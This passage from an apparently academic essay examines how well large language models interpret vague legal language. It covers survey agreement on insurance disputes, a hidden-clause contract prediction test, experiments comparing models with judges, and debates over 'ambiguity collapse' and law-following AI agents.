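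Sensitivity to format therefore looks like a fault that better models can largely overcome. But some changes of wording change the question. A judge might ask whether installing a trampoline can count as landscaping, or whether people would normally call it landscaping, and a good model should answer these questions differently. Even with a better model, someone still has to decide which question the insurance policy makes relevant.

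### Agreement with ordinary readers

A model can answer consistently and still be wrong about how people read a text. More than 1,300 native English speakers in the United States had already judged the 138 insurance disputes, about 30 people for each. Purushothama and colleagues compared the share who thought the policyholder was covered with a score for each model:

Δ = *p*(covered) − *p*(not covered)

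The score runs from −1, when the model gives all the probability to "not covered", to 1, when it gives all of it to "covered". The researchers fitted a straight line to the scores and the human shares and calculated *R*², the proportion of the variation in people's answers that the line accounts for. GPT-4 had the highest *R*², 0.60, on the plain yes-or-no question. The largest Llama model with instruction training reached 0.52, and no other model exceeded 0.27 even in its best format. These figures somewhat understate the models' performance, because a sample of 30 people is a noisy measure of what speakers think, so even a perfect model would have an *R*² below 1.

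The researchers also used GPT-4's scores to predict what most people had answered. With a cut-off chosen using the human answers, the predictions were right in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for always predicting "covered". One wrong prediction involved a sculptor who filled a bath with paint, which damaged the house when the bath cracked. Her policy covered a sudden flow of water from an internal source, such as a burst pipe. GPT-4's score was strongly in favour of cover, but only 17% of people answered "covered".

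Purushothama and colleagues think that an error rate of one in six defeats the purpose of the tool. Eric Martínez obtained very similar numbers in *Traditional and Computational Canons* (2025) but drew the opposite conclusion. He found that GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of items drawn from real cases about ordinary meaning, and on 83% of those where laypeople had a clear majority view. He concluded that models can track the lay consensus at least as often as courts do. The comparison with courts is more useful to a judge who would otherwise rely on intuition, but the judge cannot tell from an average over many items whether the model is wrong in the present case.

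Newsom answered worries about variation by saying that speakers vary too, but this helps only if the models vary in the way speakers do. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on 25 legal questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers tended to align with people's, but they varied less and leaned towards governments and corporations. On a question about detaining immigrants, a model's answer was higher than a person's in about 94% of comparisons. A judge who polled several models could therefore get the typical answer roughly right and still underestimate how much people disagree.

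Better models could improve on all these figures, and researchers can measure the improvement by asking people the same questions. Once a model has matched people on many words, a court would have some reason to trust it on a similar word that nobody has surveyed. That would support using models to describe how people use a word, as Newsom came to prefer.

### The missing answer key

A match with survey answers helps less when a court wants to know something other than how people use words. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein (2026) argue that anyone who wants to interpret law with LLMs has to close two gaps. One, the reliability gap, concerns whether the method gives consistent results that others can reproduce. They investigated Arbel and Hoffman's methods and found, as Waldon and colleagues report, that the results depend heavily on minor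 implementation choices. Researchers who made different but equally sensible choices could have reached different conclusions about the same contracts.

The other is an epistemic gap, meaning that even a perfectly consistent method might not measure what its users think it measures. Proponents point to the quantity of training text, the numerical scores and the persuasiveness of the replies, but none of these shows that a reply captures legal meaning. The usual test is to try the method on cases with a ground truth, an independently known right answer. An engineer can test a new thermometer in boiling water, but there is no obvious equivalent for the meaning of a contract. Court rulings can't serve as the ground truth, because Arbel and Hoffman want to use models to check whether courts are right. When their models' reading of Duke Ellington's royalty contract differed from that of New York's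 highest court, the difference could not show which reading was wrong.

How strong this objection is depends on what the judge wants to know. If the judge wants to know how people use "landscaping", a survey provides something close to a ground truth. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledged that what the parties to a contract meant is seldom known independently. An answer about whether a toy car is a vehicle under a park rule is even harder to check, because neither Hart's nor Dworkin's account of borderline cases gives an agreed answer to compare it with.

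Proponents have replied with an experiment that hides a clause from a model and scores the model's answer against it. *Generative Gap Filling* also argues that a model's uncertainty can be measured, so that courts can choose when to be sceptical. But checking that measure also requires known answers. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers, testing whether its confidence is justified means checking whether about 90 of them are right. For a related reason, Purushothama and colleagues decline to treat their models' probabilities as confidence.

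More capable models would not supply the missing answers. Nobody can score human judges' readings of borderline cases either, but a judge has legal authority to decide such cases and has to give reasons. A chatbot has no such authority, so a court that relies on its answer needs some other ground for thinking the answer is correct.

### Asking for arguments instead

Waldon and colleagues propose that a judge could ask a chatbot for arguments on each side, much as judges test their ideas on law clerks, and then decide which arguments are good. This "dialectical" use, as they call it, does not require the chatbot to be right, though the judge still has to check any factual claims. Variation between models becomes helpful, because another model's reply may contain an argument the judge had missed.

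They tried this on "physically restrained", asking Ministral for the strongest argument that the phrase requires tangible force and, in a new conversation, for the strongest argument that it does not. The argument in favour included sensible examples, such as police restraining a protester, but also a Merriam-Webster definition that does not exist. The argument against used the examples of a child told to stay in a room and a person who feels unable to leave a crowded room because of social norms. The researchers doubted that ordinary speakers would call either of them physically restrained.

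Even so, the examples pointed to an ambiguity in "physically restrained", which the paper illustrates with "verbally restrained". A committee chairman verbally restrained a senator by using words to stop him from starting a fight. A baseball pitcher was "verbally restrained" because he was careful about what he said. Similarly, "physically restrained" can describe someone whom another person holds back by physical means, or someone who limits their own movements. A cashier who stands still at gunpoint is restrained only in the second sense.

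The authors think the context of the sentencing guidelines favours reading "physical restraint" as restraint by physical means. The neighbouring provision applies if the robber "abducted" someone, which is also something one person does to another. The guidelines define physical restraint as forcible, and their examples are tying, binding and locking up. The authors therefore agree with Newsom about the result in *Deleon* but not the reason. Newsom thought that bodily contact or a physical object was part of the phrase's ordinary meaning, while they think the phrase has two ordinary readings and the context shows which one applies. They sent this analysis to the US Sentencing Commission in February 2025. In April the Commission announced a revision that would limit the longer sentence to cases where someone's movement was restricted "through physical contact or confinement".

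It is hard to tell how much the chatbot contributed. Ministral never stated the ambiguity. Trained linguists found it with the help of two doubtful examples, which a judge might have dismissed. The paper also makes no comparison with what they would have found without a chatbot. Resolving an ambiguity does not remove vagueness, either. A court that adopts the "physical means" reading still has to decide whether a robber who blocks a doorway has physically restrained the person inside.

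## Tests of whether models can apply open-ended law

Critics had objected that legal interpretation has no answer key, so Arbel and Hoffman designed a test with known answers for *Generative Gap Filling*. They took real contracts, hid a clause that the parties had negotiated, and asked readers to predict what it provided. They could then mark each prediction right or wrong by comparing it with the original clause.

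### Predicting a hidden clause

The first three contracts, all from court files, were a booking agreement for a rapper's European tour, an injured worker's fee agreement with a law firm, and a supply contract between a bottle maker and a tea company. For each, the researchers wrote a dispute that the hidden clause would settle. In the first dispute, the rapper is hurt in a fall and cancels a concert, and the booking agency still wants its commission. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose among four answers. The hidden clause gave the agency its full commission unless the agency's gross negligence had caused the cancellation.

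Guessing would score 25%. The 465 lay readers averaged 55%, the 77 law students did slightly better, and the 48 lawyers and judges reached 59%. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, together scored 88%, and the weakest scored 70%. Readers also answered a second question about the clause's details, such as when the agency would lose its commission. The models got both questions right 54% of the time and the human readers about 26%, compared with 6% for guessing.

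Lawyers and models both struggled with the bottle contract. The tea company had forecast that it would need an extra truckload of bottles, the manufacturer made them, and the tea company refused to take them. In Hoffman's *Contract MadLibs*, lawyers scored 37.5% on this dispute and lay readers scored 61.6%. The lawyers who got it wrong mostly assumed that the tea company owed money only for signed purchase orders. That arrangement is sensible and may be the usual one, but these parties had agreed otherwise. The models made a similar mistake about the price. In 84 runs, a model correctly answered that the tea company had to pay, but none of those runs gave the right price, and 81 gave the ordinary price listed elsewhere in the contract.

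Marking the bottle dispute also required some interpretation, even though the exact words of the hidden clause were known. The clause let the manufacturer charge for bottles made on a forecast if they had become obsolete, had been in storage for more than three months, or were left over when the contract ended. One option was that the buyer had to pay because it gave a projection, and another was that it had to pay because the bottles had been held for a long time. The researchers accepted only the first, though they admitted the second was tempting. On a literal reading, the clause seems to require both a forecast and something like long storage.

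### How much the contract contributed

A model might do well on this test without using the contract, because it knows what such contracts usually contain. To check this, the researchers gave the models the contract's title and the dispute but not the contract, and the score fell from 88% to 68%. Guessing would score 25%, so the models beat guessing by 63 points with the contract and by 43 points without it. About two thirds of the gain (43/63) therefore did not depend on seeing the contract, which matches Arbel and Hoffman's own estimate.

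The whole measured benefit of reading came from one of the three contracts. Removing the booking agreement lowered the models' scores almost to the level of guessing, while removing the fee agreement or the bottle contract did not lower them. A part of the booking agreement that readers could see included the sentence "A cancellation does not affect the right of Agency to Commission." Arbel and Hoffman point out that this sentence does not settle how much commission is due or mention gross negligence. But it answers most of the question, so the models' success looks more like careful reading of a long document than the reconstruction of an unwritten term. Careful reading is still valuable, since only 32% of lay readers got this dispute right.

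In another check, the researchers redrafted each contract to favour the other side but kept the same questions and answers. The models' score fell to 60%, though it is not entirely clear what this figure measures. Hoffman describes the models' changed predictions as incorrect, which suggests that the researchers were still marking against the original clause. In that case, 60% of the answers matched the original deal even though the contract now favoured the other side. But *Generative Gap Filling* also treats 60% as an estimate of the models' accuracy on unusual deals, which would make sense if the researchers had marked against the redrafted deal. Either way, the models' expectations influenced their answers much more than the text did, and the paper calls the models "excessively obstinate".

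The researchers then tested the same six models on 119 commercial contracts, almost all filed in 2025 and 2026, and the models scored 87%. Of these contracts, 112 were too recent to have been in the training data of GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, and both models did as well on those as on the whole set. Scores were highest for standardised documents such as promissory notes (98%) and lowest for indemnification clauses (61%), which parties tend to negotiate individually. When the hidden clause followed the usual legal or market default, the models were right about 94% of the time, compared with 60% when it departed from the default. A model sorted the clauses into these two groups, so the exact figures are tentative.

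All six models got the same five contracts wrong, each of which reversed a default. One was a licence that let the licensee sublicense to anyone without asking. On two of the five, all six chose the same wrong answer. A judge who consulted the six models about the sublicensing clause would have received the same wrong answer from all or nearly all of them. Consulting several models, as Newsom advises, therefore protects against one model's peculiarities but not against assumptions the models share.

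### From a hidden clause to a borderline case

The experiment is a good answer to the claim that nobody can ever check a model's reading of a contract. It supports using models to predict what parties meant when they had agreed on something. It is less clear how well the result applies to terms the parties never wrote. Other parts of a contract may refer to a written clause, as the booking agreement did, but they may contain no such traces of a term nobody drafted. Lawsuits may also involve unusually hard cases, since parties who can predict the result tend to settle. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge both problems, but they think the first may be offset because parties tend to write down what is not obvious, which would make written terms harder to guess.

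They also exclude from their claim disputes over a term that the parties disagreed about and left out so that they could sign, because there was no shared intention to recover. Nor does the claim cover disputes where the legal test is what would be fair rather than what the parties would have chosen.

Predicting a hidden clause correctly does not settle borderline cases, because the clause itself can be vague. Suppose a model correctly predicts that the agency in the booking agreement loses its commission only for gross negligence. If the artist fell because the agency had ignored a complaint about a wet stage, someone still has to decide whether that was gross or ordinary negligence. There may be no other clause that settles it, and if Hart was right about such cases, a judge has to make a choice. The models' 88% is not evidence of how well they would make that choice.

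Pruss and Allen (2025) argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that even if a model could match the public's understanding of a statute's words very closely, applying those words would still require a value judgement, such as which harms a ban on vehicles is meant to prevent. They add that predicting public opinion gives a model no democratic authority to make that judgement. Supporters of textualism could reply that following the public's understanding is a way of respecting the legislature's words. This reply is stronger for cars than for electric toy cars, because the public may have no settled understanding of whether toy cars count as vehicles.

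### Giving models the cases that judges decided

Researchers can also compare models directly with judges. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) gave 32 American federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. Some judges received a precedent that supported the lower court's decision, and others received one that did not. Spamann and Kloehn also varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed, which was legally irrelevant. Changing how sympathetic the defendant seemed moved the rate at which judges upheld the decision by 45 percentage points, while changing the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had expected the precedent to matter more.

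Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and got the opposite result. The precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. Law students had behaved in much the same way. Posner and Saran also tried prompts meant to make GPT-4o decide more like the human judges, but these failed.

GPT-4o seems to have been more faithful to the law than the judges in how it handled sympathy, since the researchers had chosen characteristics that should not have mattered. Its heavy reliance on the precedent was not necessarily better judging, because Spamann and Kloehn describe the precedent as weak, and a court may have good reason to give a weak precedent little weight. The human result also rests on only about eight judges for each version of the case.

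A later experiment bears more directly on open-ended law because it compared a rule with a standard. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a dispute about a car accident. They told some judges to imagine that they sat in Wyoming, which follows the rule that the law of the place of the accident governs, and others that they sat in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, a standard.

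The researchers found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges' decisions, or that the rule constrained them more than the standard did. They found no effect of sympathy this time. A later account, *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023), added that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to choose the law of the place of the accident anyway, apparently treating the standard as if it were the older rule.

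In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave this dispute to newer models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result every time, under both the rule and the standard. Some other models did not, which suggests the ability has improved. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, reports that the human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

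A perfect score under a standard depends on how Posner and Saran defined an error, which was any departure from the result that the law appeared to require. They admit that a judge who departs from that result may be using the discretion that the standard gives. They could count errors only because the facts pointed to one state clearly enough for one answer to be correct. The experiment therefore shows that current models can apply a standard to a fairly clear case. It does not show how they would handle a case in which the connections to Kansas and Nebraska were evenly balanced, and nobody could have scored such a case in the same way.

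The models' consistency makes Posner sceptical. Since law students also apply the law rigidly, he asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges. He thinks that judges respond to experience and social context, while models learn from the official reasons in published opinions. In a close case, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

But neither experiment shows that the judges' departures from the law were wise. A judge who is more lenient because a war criminal seems likeable is not obviously exercising good judgement, and misreading the facts of a car accident is a mistake. A model's consistency is an advantage for people who depend on courts to treat them alike. Defending human discretion requires cases in which following the rule would be unjust and a good judge would see why.

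In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) studied that kind of conflict in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The models followed the rules more rigidly than people did, and their decisions varied less. The models in *Silicon Formalism* are newer, but their perfect record in the accident case doesn't suggest that models are becoming more flexible.

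### Vague rules for AI systems

AI companies also write rules in ordinary language for their own models. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed for its Claude models, a model criticises and revises its replies according to a list of written principles. Some of these are very open-ended, such as choosing the reply that is less risky for humanity in the long run.

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Luxi He and colleagues asked a panel of models to apply Anthropic's principles to the same situations. According to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026), the models often disagreed, and a principle about humanity's benefit divided them in 85% of situations. The 2025 paper treats this mainly as a problem of inconsistency. It proposes rewriting the principles until the models agree, or telling the models which methods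 of interpretation to use, much as courts follow established rules for reading statutes.

Both remedies could make an AI system more predictable, which matters to its users. But the Generative Gap Filling results show that models can agree on a wrong answer, so agreement alone does not show that they understand a principle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues take disagreement between models as a sign that reasonable people would also disagree about what benefits humanity. That is plausible for such a broad principle, but models also change their answers when a question is reworded, so their disagreement may instead reflect sensitivity to wording. Asking people to judge the same situations would help to separate these explanations.

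*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that developers build AI agents to obey the law. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as making purchases or sending messages. The proposal relies on models' ability to reason about what the law requires. The accident experiment gives some evidence that models can do this when the law is clear, at least if they have the relevant facts and legal materials. It does not test whether an agent would then act on its conclusion.

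Vague law is harder for an agent than for a judge's assistant, because the agent may have to act before anyone reviews its interpretation. Suppose the law requires a business to give customers "reasonable" notice before it raises prices, and an agent has to decide whether five days is enough. There may be no correct answer until a court rules.

The proposal could still work despite this, since people have to obey vague laws too. A careful manager would give 30 days' notice, or ask a lawyer if there was a reason to hurry. Developers could similarly train an agent to avoid doubtful conduct when little would be lost by doing so, and to consult a person otherwise. The agent would then need to recognise borderline cases, which is a different skill from answering clear ones correctly and one that none of the experiments on contracts or judges tested directly.

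### Questions left open on purpose

Drafters sometimes choose vague words because they want someone else to decide later, or because they cannot agree. Diplomats may settle on a loose clause that each government can accept for its own reasons. Companies negotiating a merger often let the buyer withdraw after a "material adverse change" without specifying how bad the change must be. Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry that a model asked about such language will pick one reading and present it as the answer. They call this "ambiguity collapse", using "ambiguity" to include vagueness.

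Their objection applies even to a reliable model. When a judge asks a model whether installing a trampoline is landscaping, they argue, the question assumes that there is one correct answer and that the model can supply it. They dispute the first assumption, whereas most critics dispute the second. If the word allows several readings, a judge should compare them, choose one and give reasons that an appeal court can examine. A model's confident "yes" can hide that there was a choice to make. Agreement among all models might make this worse, because people would be less likely to notice the alternatives.

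The authors acknowledge that people and institutions also settle open questions, but they think models differ because so many people ask the same few systems, users tend to treat the reply as final, and there is usually no procedure for challenging it. Courts can avoid a premature answer by deciding a case on narrow grounds or declining to hear a dispute that is not ready. A model that labels millions of social media posts as hateful or acceptable settles the meaning of "hateful" in practice, without any comparable process.

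The best reply is that somebody often has to decide, and that a model can help without hiding the choice. The court had to decide whether James Snell's insurer had a duty to defend him, even though "landscaping" was vague. Bard, one of the chatbots consulted in that case, acknowledged the difficulty by telling Newsom that there was no right or wrong answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models must often choose a reading to be useful, and they recommend designs that show users several. They describe a content-moderation system that gives a model several paraphrases of the same policy. If the model's verdicts conflict, the system sends the post to the people who wrote the policy. The system thus uses the model's sensitivity to wording to find borderline cases, although the same sensitivity is a fault when a judge wants one reliable answer.

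Arbel and Hoffman propose letting the parties name a model in their contract, which is another way to keep the choice with people. The parties could run a draft through the model before signing, see how it would fill each gap, and write a different term if they disliked the result. This would prevent many accidental gaps but not deliberate ones, because a party that dislikes the model's prediction may still keep quiet to avoid losing the deal. The court would then have to find out whether the parties had accepted the prediction or only put off an argument, and it could not determine that from the model's confidence in its prediction.
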